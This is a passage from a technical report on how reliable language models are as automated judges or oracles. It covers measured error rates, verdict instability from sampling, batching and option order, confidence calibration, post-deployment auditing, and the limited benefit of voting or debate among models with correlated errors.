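The estimate is sensitive to the error rates. The same 590 refusals would imply that 3.8 per cent of claims were invalid if the false-rejection rate were 3 per cent, and 6.2 per cent if it were 1 per cent. Higher error rates also make the estimate more sensitive to errors in the observed share. With GPT-4's rates from Blocksworld, the denominator is only 0.14, so an error of one percentage point in that share would shift the estimate by about seven points. When *a* and *r* add up to 1, the verdicts carry no information about the cases and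 the formula is undefined. Even a perfect estimate of *p* does not identify which of the 590 refusals are wrong.

### GPT-5 against formal tools

Software offers some of the best reference verdicts, because people can often demonstrate that a program breaks a rule. In Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu's *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025), GPT-5 judged whether smart contracts in Solidity, the most widely used smart-contract language, had certain properties, such as that the sum of all customers' credits never exceeds the money the contract holds. The researchers wrote several versions of five contracts, many with deliberate bugs, and established by hand which properties held in each. For the two most complex contracts, they also wrote programs that demonstrated the violations.

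GPT-5 was right on 92 per cent of 667 tasks and GPT-4 on 63 per cent. The researchers also ran two established verification tools, SolCMC and the Certora Prover, each on the tasks its specification language can express. A false acceptance means reporting that a property holds when it does not. The rates below are calculated from the study's counts and exclude tasks on which the checker gave no answer.

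| Tasks | Checker | No answer | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 667 | GPT-5 | 0 | 9% | 7% |
| All 667 | GPT-4 | 11 | 39% | 34% |
| 494 that Certora can express | Certora | 5 | 24% | 22% |
| The same 494 | GPT-5 | 0 | 10% | 7% |
| 254 that SolCMC can express | SolCMC | 48 | 13% | 26% |
| The same 254 | GPT-5 | 0 | 14% | 5% |

The formal tools, SolCMC and Certora, make so many mistakes because both simplify how Solidity behaves to keep the computation manageable, and Certora sometimes reports a violation in a state that the contract can never reach. SolCMC was slightly better than GPT-5 at avoiding false acceptances, the more dangerous error here, but it gave no answer on 48 tasks. Its accuracy is 81 per cent excluding those tasks and 66 per cent counting them as failures. For a caller that can escalate, no answer is much better than a wrong one, but GPT-5 never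 answered "unknown", although it was allowed to.

GPT-5's performance varied widely between contracts. It missed 3 of 68 violations in a simple bank contract but 15 of 85 in one that divides payments among shareholders. The researchers also read its explanations for 273 correct answers and found logical errors in only two, although 26 left out a necessary assumption or step.

About half of the test properties were false, which is probably far more than in a contract ready for release. If only 5 per cent were false and GPT-5's error rates stayed the same, about 60 per cent of the violations it reported would be false alarms. An auditor might accept that, because checking a false alarm takes some time, while missing a real bug can cost millions. It would be a bigger problem in a system that automatically blocked every flagged release.

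Bartoletti and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on the properties from two of Certora's professional audits. These contracts run to thousands of lines and had no independent set of correct answers, so the researchers examined the disagreements one by one. In 12 cases, the audit's plain-language description did not match the formal specification that Certora had checked, and GPT-5's answer was correct for the description. In 6 others, Certora had checked a modified contract. GPT-5 was at fault in 7 cases, making arithmetic errors with scientific notation in 4 and missing violations in 3. Scoring GPT-5 against the published audits would have wrongly counted most of these disagreements as its errors.

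### When the reference is a vote

Wen and colleagues compared models on disputed Polymarket markets, using the outcome of UMA's vote as the reference. They started with 558 disputed markets and kept the 259 that had been finally settled. Five models with web search had to settle each market under Polymarket's rules. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted.

| Model | Agreement with UMA's outcome | Same answer in all three runs |
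|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% (232) | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% (231) | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% (228) | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% (203) | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% (185) | 86.10% |

The top three are only four markets apart, too few to rank them. The last two rows show that a stable model isn't necessarily a good one. GPT-4o's search version repeated its answers far more consistently than plain GPT-4o but agreed with UMA less often.

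The scores may be somewhat too high. The prompt told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but nothing enforced this, so a search could have returned a report of the result. The study also compares the models only with chance. If most disputed markets end in "No", a program that always answered "No" would also score well. The study doesn't give separate agreement rates for "Yes" and "No" outcomes, so readers cannot tell how much of the agreement comes from a tendency to answer "No".

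Agreement with UMA also does not measure truth, as the suit market showed. UMA's token holders vote in proportion to their stakes, so a few large holders can decide a close question. Suppose UMA's voters are wrong in 5 per cent of disputed yes-or-no markets. A model that agrees with them 90 per cent of the time could be right in as few as 85 per cent of those markets, if it repeats all of their mistakes, or as many as 95 per cent, if it avoids them all. Agreement is the right measure for a deployer who only wants a cheaper substitute for the vote that gives the same results, but a bettor who thinks the vote was wrong gains nothing from a model that reproduces it.

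### Judges and caseworkers

Law has written criteria, but the legally correct outcome of a real case is often unclear. Researchers have therefore reused experiments in which real judges decided an invented or adapted case. In one, 31 American federal judges and 91 law students heard an appeal against a war-crimes conviction. The experimenters varied one factor that was supposed to matter, whether an earlier ruling favoured upholding the conviction, and one that was not, whether the defendant was remorseful or openly mocked the tribunal.

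Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o four versions of the same appeal, 25 times each. When the earlier ruling favoured conviction, the model upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs, compared with about 65 per cent of the judges. With a remorseful defendant, the model still upheld it every time, while only 40 per cent of the judges did. The students behaved much like the model. The earlier ruling was persuasive but not binding, so judges who departed from it broke no rule. The experiment therefore shows what influences each kind of decider but doesn't give an error rate.

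A second experiment comes closer to one. In it, a passenger is severely injured in a car accident, and a court sets her damages for pain and similar harms at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so the judge must choose which state's law applies. In half of the versions, the court is in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half, it is in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took this to be the state where both parties lived.

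By this standard, 61 federal judges were right 52 per cent of the time. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that GPT-5 was right in all 200 runs, as was Gemini 3 Pro. The older models ranged from 92 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro down to 50 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's overall score could be mistaken for guessing, because it doesn't show that the model got every South Dakota version right and every Wyoming version wrong. The model seems to have applied the law of the parties' home state whatever the court's own rule was.

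Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures were errors. South Dakota's test lists several connections to weigh, and they think a court there could reasonably choose the place of the accident. The judges applied the cap in 31 per cent of decisions, against 46 per cent in the designers' answer key, which suggests that some of them thought it unjust to cut a badly injured woman's compensation. Wyoming's rule leaves less room for discretion. An average of about 77 per cent of the judges followed it across its four versions of the case, so the model's lead is smaller there but still large. The 200 runs repeat one case in eight versions, so they are strong evidence only about that dispute.

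Models have done worse on less mechanical legal tasks, though mostly in tests of older systems. In *Beyond Words* (2026), Scher asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the legal texts in eight federal appeals cases were ambiguous. It disagreed with the court in half of them, but with so few cases the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, where they averaged 72 per cent for factual correctness but less than 40 per cent for legal reasoning. One of the judges who marked the answers said "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which tested models on the wording of 138 insurance scenarios, warns judges against a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong.

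Administrative decisions may have several reference standards that contradict one another. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used confidential records of homeless households in St. Louis. The study had models compare households two at a time, combined the results into a ranking by need, and compared this ranking with the scores from the city's official questionnaires and with caseworkers' actual decisions. The models' rankings differed from run to run, from model to model and from the official scores. They predicted the caseworkers' decisions less well than the official scores, which were not good predictors either. In a simpler task with ten pairs of households, however, the models made choices similar to those of ordinary members of the public.

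So a vendor could truthfully advertise the models as consistent with human judgement even though a critic could truthfully deny it. The city would first have to decide whether it wants the questionnaire's priorities, the caseworkers' or the public's, and it can't decide that from an accuracy figure.

### Judging research proposals

Some tasks are hard for models even when the reference answer is fairly clear. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose correctly in 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for human experts. Every other model, including several released that summer, scored within the range that chance could explain.

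Ten researchers scored 135 proposals to provide the human labels, and at first their preferences matched those of colleagues only 53 per cent of the time. After pairs of researchers discussed their disagreements, agreement on the judgements they felt strongly about was 68 per cent. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The test therefore consists of the easier comparisons, and models would probably do no better on close ones.

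Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. A deployer could likewise try removing from the prompt anything the models don't need to apply the criterion.

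### Auditing an oracle in use

A test before launch can't show what happens afterwards, so the deployer also has to audit. The simplest method is to draw a random sample of the oracle's past decisions, have a reliable person decide the same cases without seeing the verdicts, and count the differences. Suppose an auditor does this for 300 claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9 per cent when *e* is 1 per cent and smaller when *e* is higher. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent.

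If *n* cases contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*. One error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

A 1 per cent error rate means 100 wrong verdicts among the insurer's 10,000. If a certain kind of document misleads the model once in 5,000 claims, a sample of 300 claims has a 94 per cent chance of missing the error. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without an error, or three years' worth of claims. Samani and Atkeson add that an average can hide rare but very large errors, and one wrongly approved festival claim may cost as much as hundreds of claims for small concerts.

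A simple random sample also contains few of the rarer type of case. In the invented example, 300 random claims would include about 15 invalid ones, of which the model would have wrongly approved about 3. That is too few to estimate a false-acceptance rate. Sampling refusals and approvals separately works better. Among 300 refusals the auditor would find about 97 mistakes, too many to overlook. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor must weight each group by its real share of the claims.

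Complaints are no substitute for this. Organisers whose valid claims were refused will often object, but those who received money they weren't owed have no reason to. Samani and Atkeson recommend measuring again after every change of model, and continuing to check a random sample even after the model has done well, since a deployer that stops checking won't notice if it gets worse. Using a second model as the auditor is cheaper, but models can share errors, and the audit would then count a shared mistake as a correct verdict. The records must also keep the model's original verdict. If a claims handler corrects it and only the correction is recorded, the audit measures the model and the handler together.

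Audits and tests measure accuracy only on cases like the ones they contain. UMA's bot, for example, was much better at settling markets on sports and prices than markets on politicians' phrases. Its accuracy would be 96.6 per cent on a test with nine questions of the first type for every one of the second, but 85.7 per cent on an even mix. Selecting cases by difficulty has a similar effect. Bartoletti and colleagues left out tasks when they were unsure of the answer, which probably made their test easier than real auditing, while Wen and colleagues used only disputed markets, which are harder than most. The insurer's best test set would be a random sample of its own recent claims, including the confusing ones, but it would still contain no claims from people who have since learned what the model tends to approve.

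## Whether the same case gets the same verdict

Two insurers might each use a model that decides 95 per cent of claims correctly. The first model always fails on the same kind of claim, such as one with conflicting dates. The second fails on a random 5 per cent, so a claimant refused today might be paid tomorrow on the same documents. The models are equally accurate, but only the first treats like cases alike, and its errors are easier to find and fix.

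An unstable oracle also lets people resubmit a case until they get the answer they want. If the model refuses a particular invalid claim nine times in ten, an organiser who can submit it seven times has a 52 per cent chance of at least one approval. The insurer could likewise rerun a valid claim until the model refuses it. Making the first verdict final helps, but a lightly edited claim may pass as a new case.

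Now suppose that an oracle returns its usual verdict on a yes-or-no case in 90 per cent of runs. The chance that five independent runs all agree is 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or 59 per cent. Researchers would report different "flip rates" for this same oracle:

- Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, counts runs that depart from the most common verdict, which gives 10 per cent.
- Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, counts pairs of runs that disagree, which gives 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent.
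- *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that read medical images, counts a question if any rewording changes the answer. With four rewordings, that gives 41 per cent.

An average over many cases does not show how instability is spread across them. An oracle that always gives the same verdict on 80 per cent of cases and chooses at random between two verdicts on the rest also returns its usual verdict in 90 per cent of runs, but its five runs all agree on 81 per cent of cases. Real models are closer to this pattern, with most of the instability in a minority of cases.

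### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. If "pay" has a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3, a caller using temperature 1 will get a refusal three times in ten.

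Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose the better of two answers, or declare a tie, on each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6 per cent of runs departed from the most common verdict. The two models' medians were only 4 and 6 per cent, but on one question the most common verdict came up in just 44 per cent of runs. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run majority 95 per cent of the time. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it.

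These figures probably overstate the effect of sampling alone, because Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality and shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the changes may come from order.

### Rounding and server load

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but identical requests can still produce different texts. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

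Rounding can lead a model to give different verdicts on the same case. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. The order of addition therefore affects the result. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which it adds numbers. That size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and that token can change everything after it, including the verdict.

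The lab rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of the routines took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS later cut the average slowdown to about 34 per cent (*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). A deployer that runs an open model on its own servers can use this fix, but a customer of a provider's service depends on the provider to adopt it.

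Responses may differ in wording but still give the same verdict. To measure verdicts rather than wording, Ayyagari had four models compare the same pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero, using fixed model versions. On the Arena-Hard question set, two runs disagreed on 0.13 per cent of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The highest figure was 9.7 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another set. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause, and the server may have hidden some variation by reusing stored responses.

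Gemini gave the same verdict in every run on 87.5 per cent of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the rest, about 40 per cent of pairs of runs gave different verdicts. Ayyagari also used the verdicts to rank ten models. The errors largely averaged out in the rankings, and Gemini's runs all produced the same top five, but averaging over many comparisons doesn't help an organiser with only one claim.

### The order of options and documents

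An escrow dispute usually reaches the model as two statements, one after the other. Researchers measure the effect of order by swapping the two items and running the comparison again. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) did this with 16 models in *Reliability without Validity*. The median model changed its verdict on 9 per cent of pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of general questions, and on 17 per cent from JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively right.

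Verdicts are less consistent when the options are close in quality. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, used summaries of 200 science articles, each limited to about a tenth of the article's length. When four models had to choose the better of two summaries, between 24 and 53 per cent of their choices changed when the summaries were swapped. The models usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt, so moving the article could reverse the bias. Adding an "equal" option and a reflection step cut disagreements between the two orders by 44 to 65 per cent. An automated system can also run both orders and treat a changed verdict as "cannot decide".

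The order of the options affects people's answers too. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares models with human survey respondents, reports that reversing the options in one question about politics changed the share of people choosing a given answer by about 4.4 percentage points. The same reversal shifted a Mistral model's answers by about 10.6 points and those of three other models by half a point or less.

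### Irrelevant rewording

Simple rewording has a small effect on recent models' decisions. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave three leading models ethical decisions about patients in several wordings. Fewer than 9 per cent of decisions differed from the model's usual one when the wording changed, compared with 3 per cent when the same wording was repeated, and the difference was not statistically significant. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, eight of nine models always gave the same answers across paraphrases, while people did so about 85 per cent of the time.

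*Framing Matters* (2026) tested models from six families and found that retelling a situation in value-laden language changed decisions 21 percentage points more often than neutral paraphrase did. Merely making the story more vivid had almost no extra effect. An organiser who describes a cancelled concert as a blow to a struggling community may therefore influence the verdict more than one who only describes the cancellation vividly.

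The verdict can also change when the deployer rewords its instructions without changing their meaning. In Yagubyan's test, the majority verdict changed in 25 per cent of cases, though the test covered only ten questions and the same two small models.

Accuracy scores can miss changes in individual verdicts. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that paraphrasing factual questions changed the accuracy of nine model set-ups by less than three percentage points. If ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong answers become right, accuracy stays the same, but twenty people get a different result.

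### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is a Google benchmark that tests models on both repeats and variants of the same task. It has 136 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Each task has four versions that need the same skill but differ in details like names or layout. A task qualified only if at least three of four people solved the original version.

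The researchers ran 18 models six times on each of the 544 prompts. They used these runs to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four versions of a task correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The best five models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on a single try but averaged 86 per cent on this stricter measure.

| Model | Right on one try | Right four times on the same prompt | Right all 16 times |
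|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

If errors were random, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 60 per cent of the time. The real scores are much higher because the errors cluster on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra's score hardly falls when it has to answer the same prompt correctly four times. It loses most of its points when the details change, often because it fails one version of a task and solves the other three. Running such a model again on the same prompt would reveal few of its errors.

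Models fail less often at everyday work than on the benchmark, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong. About 73 per cent of wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters when a model assesses a photograph of storm damage but not when it reads a written policy. On text-only tasks, the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 per cent on the strict measure. People were right on 91 per cent of single attempts at the original versions, but the researchers did not test them on 16 in a row.

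### The model's own style

If a model favours text that resembles its own, an organiser could gain an advantage by drafting a claim with the model that will judge it. The evidence for such a preference is mixed. Zarei and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120b to write and judge summaries, and found no overall preference for its own work compared with the other judges' verdicts. Ayyagari found one suspicious result in a ranking of ten models, where Gemini 2.5 Pro placed itself above Qwen3-235B but all three Claude judges put Qwen first. However, some answers had been cut off at a length limit, and judges may differ in how they treat incomplete answers.

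Neither result shows how large self-preference is in general. A deployer could measure it on its own cases by having several models rewrite the same claim letters without changing the facts, then comparing the verdicts on each version.

Length is easier to measure, but the results conflict. In Zarei and colleagues' first test, the longer summary won 74 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. Some of those wins may have been deserved, because a longer summary can include more of the article. The longer summary's share fell to 57 per cent when the two were nearly equal in length. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of 21 models.

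### Changes of model version

A provider can change the model behind a service without any change to the caller's code. Norman and colleagues warn that such updates are sometimes silent, and they ran all their tests within five weeks. Providers also retire old versions. Kelly and colleagues report that after Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash, requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Ayyagari had to drop a planned comparison because an older Gemini version became unavailable on the platform during the study.

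Moving from one release to the next can change many verdicts. In Ayyagari's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed on the order of about 5 of 45 pairs of models. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 85.7 per cent of single tries and Fable 5.2 on 93.4 per cent, so at least 7.7 per cent of answers must have changed. Both studies compared announced releases and did not measure silent updates, which could be much smaller.

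A deployer can request a fixed version where the provider offers one, and rerun the same set of old cases every week. If about 3 per cent of verdicts normally change between runs and one week 12 per cent do, the deployer has reason to suspect an update. Providers eventually withdraw fixed versions, so if someone disputes a verdict two years later, it may be impossible to run the same model again.

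### Testing without knowing the right answer

Most of these studies use an *invariance test*: they change something that should not affect the verdict and count how many verdicts change. The insurer could run one on 200 past claims without knowing which were valid. Suppose it first runs every claim twice unchanged, and 4 verdicts (2 per cent) differ between the runs. It then rewords each organiser's letter, keeping all the facts, and 20 verdicts differ from the first run. Rewording therefore changes many more verdicts than repeating the run does.

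The result also gives a minimum error rate. If every claim has one right answer, pay or refuse, then each of the 20 claims whose verdict changed got one right verdict and one wrong one. At least 20 of the 400 verdicts are therefore wrong, which is 5 per cent, or half the flip rate. The two verdicts on each of the other 180 claims may both be right or both be wrong.

Someone still has to decide which details should not affect the outcome. The order of the documents clearly should not. A defendant's remorse, which Posner and Saran varied in their study of a war-crimes appeal, should not affect whether a conviction stands but might properly affect the sentence.

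An oracle that refuses every claim would pass any invariance test. The insurer therefore also needs to change facts that matter and check that the verdict changes. For example, it could move the organiser's announcement from the evening before the city's order to the afternoon after it.

An oracle can be perfectly repeatable and still wrong, as GPT-4.1 was on the Wyoming versions of Posner and Saran's accident case. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small model, scored 0.992 for repeatability, where 1 is perfect. But it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69 per cent of the time, even though each answer appeared in both, and it was right on only about 65 per cent of JudgeBench pairs. Swapping the answers exposed this bias, which repeating the same prompt would have missed.

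### What a model's confidence is worth

An oracle's confidence is useful if it shows which verdicts are likely to be wrong. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90 per cent of its verdicts with 90 per cent confidence are right. To check this, a deployer groups past verdicts by confidence and compares each group with reference verdicts. If only 750 of 1,000 verdicts with 90 per cent confidence are right, the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Even a calibrated model's confidence may not show which verdicts are likely to be wrong. If 95 per cent of claims are valid, a model that approves every claim with 95 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a deployer can't use its confidence to find the invalid claims because it is the same for every claim.

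The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of extremely hard academic questions, found calibration errors above 70 per cent in every model it tested, meaning the models were often nearly certain of wrong answers. Those models are now old, and few insurance claims are as difficult as those questions. How often models express doubt also varies by provider. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Anthropic's models hedged on 39 per cent of the prompts they failed, Google's on 14 per cent and OpenAI's on 7 per cent. The researchers did not count hedging in correct answers, so these figures don't show whether models hedge more when they are wrong.

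A second method uses the probabilities that the model computes for its words, such as 0.93 for "yes". Most providers in Norman and colleagues' study do not disclose them. When they are available, the caller has to read them at the point where the model states its verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied small open models that often begin with something else. On 924 such pairs, changing the order of the answers flipped the verdict in 90 per cent of cases when it was taken from the first token's probabilities, compared with 47.5 per cent when the model could finish its answer. The early probabilities mostly reflected which answer came first.

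The third method is to run the case several times and use the share of runs that agree as a measure of confidence. Repeating the case unchanged is a poor guide, since Qwen 3 8B would have appeared almost certain of everything. Changing an irrelevant detail between runs is more informative. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four models' verdicts with JudgeBench's reference answers. Verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers being judged were swapped were right 60 to 69 per cent of the time. Those that changed were right 47 to 51 per cent of the time, about as often as a guess.

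Of the three methods, agreement across changed prompts has the best support in these studies, though no study tests all three on the same cases. Agreement separates better verdicts from worse ones, but it is not calibrated, because three or four in ten of the verdicts that did not change after the swap were still wrong. A deployer therefore has to use cases with known answers to convert agreement into a probability, and repeat this whenever the model changes.

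## Votes, debates and appeals among several models

If one model isn't reliable enough, a caller can put the case to several and act on the majority's verdict. GenLayer, the network behind Rally and Internet Court, justifies its panels of models with Condorcet's jury theorem, a 1785 result on when a majority is more reliable than its individual members.

### The jury theorem

Suppose an odd number *n* of judges choose between two verdicts, and each is right with probability *p*. If *p* is above one half and the judges err independently, the majority is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as more judges join. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), this result assumes that the judges are equally competent and better than chance, that none influences another, and that each picks exactly one of the two options.

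*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) gives the formula for the probability that the majority is right:

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*, so each term is the chance that exactly *k* of them are right. If three judges are each right 82 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.82³, or 0.551, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.82² × 0.18, or 0.363. The majority is therefore right 91 per cent of the time. With five such judges, it is right 96 per cent of the time. But when the judges are poor, the majority is less accurate than a single judge. If three judges are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 35 per cent of the time.

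These gains depend on the judges making independent errors. If all three err on exactly the same cases, the majority is right 82 per cent of the time, the same as each judge alone, and the caller has paid for two extra opinions that don't improve accuracy.

Real panels fall between these extremes. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* used one model in three set-ups to classify speakers at city council meetings. The set-ups were right 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 per cent of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

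### A vote on prediction markets

Kota's thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested voting on the 1,189 Kalshi questions described earlier. The three models were GPT-5 nano (labelled GPT-4o in the results tables), DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, all small or old by late 2026. The simple vote counted each model equally, while the confidence-weighted vote gave more weight to models that reported higher confidence.

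The simple vote was right on 82.93 per cent of questions and the weighted vote on 83.43 per cent, compared with 82.42 per cent for DeepSeek, the best single model. The weighted vote got about 12 more questions right than DeepSeek. The thesis's paired tests compare the voting methods with each other and with debate, but not with DeepSeek, so this lead could be due to chance. Voting helped more on politics questions, where it beat the best single model by 3.2 percentage points. On elections, it scored 91.3 per cent against the best single model's 95.0, because two models sometimes outvoted the only one that was right.

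The models' errors overlapped heavily. Kota measured this with a correlation that is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same questions. The correlation was 0.529 for the OpenAI model and Llama, 0.580 for the OpenAI model and DeepSeek, and 0.689 for DeepSeek and Llama. Llama was also wrong on 77 per cent of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 19 per cent.

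Some of this overlap comes from the design of the test. All three models worked from the same ten sources, so when the search missed Glen Powell's *Saturday Night Live* episode, it misled all of them. Models that ran their own searches might share fewer errors. But the models also misread evidence in the same way, as they did with the question about Medicaid cuts, and separate searches wouldn't fix that.

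### What debate changed

Kota also had the models debate. Each model answered alone, then received the other two models' answers and reasoning with the model names removed, and could change its answer before a final vote. Accuracy was 76.11 per cent, below that of the worst single model.

The thesis calls the cause "persuasive error propagation". Models disagree mostly about ambiguous questions. When a model produces a fluent, confident argument for a wrong answer, a model with the right answer has no way to check that argument step by step, so it switches to the wrong answer. This most harmed the results of the OpenAI model, whose errors were least like the others'. It changed 26 right answers to wrong ones and only 16 wrong answers to right ones.

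Models did sometimes switch from right answers to wrong ones after reading each other's reasoning, but this can't explain the drop. They changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of two answers, whereas debate finished about 87 questions behind the weighted vote. Most of the gap was there before any model had seen another's argument. When all three models agreed in the first round of the debate, they were right 80.24 per cent of the time, compared with 88.34 per cent when they agreed in the plain vote. The debate used its own prompts, which may be the cause. The thesis is good evidence that debate didn't help on these questions, but weak evidence that it does harm.

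Debate has worked elsewhere. Kota cites an experiment by Du and colleagues in which debate among three models raised their accuracy on arithmetic problems from about 70 to 95 per cent. Models can check each other's arithmetic, but they often can't check each other's reading of an ambiguous news report.

### Whether better models err more alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. On one set of questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public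 connection between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend using a measure that corrects for accuracy, and harder questions explained little of it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted the overlap into a number of votes. Nine models from seven companies had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference verdict was the majority view of 100 people. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is:

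*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

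People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the answers counted as errors are defensible readings. But Kohli found about the same number of effective votes on a set of comparisons with definite answers. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even larger loss from voting. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority often chose the same tempting wrong option.

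| Test | Models voting | Vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets (Kota) | 3 | 83.4% | 82.4% |
| Sentence pairs (Kohli) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Comparisons with definite answers (Kohli) | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The last column overstates how well a single model would do in practice, because the researchers identified the best one after seeing the results. A deployer has to find it by testing candidates on its own cases and may pick wrongly, and voting protects against a bad pick. Still, voting rarely beats the best single model in larger collections either. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models. The vote beat the trio's best member in about 10 per cent of trios on one benchmark, 5 per cent on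 another and 0.6 per cent on the third. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested juries that took the median score, and none clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of cases.

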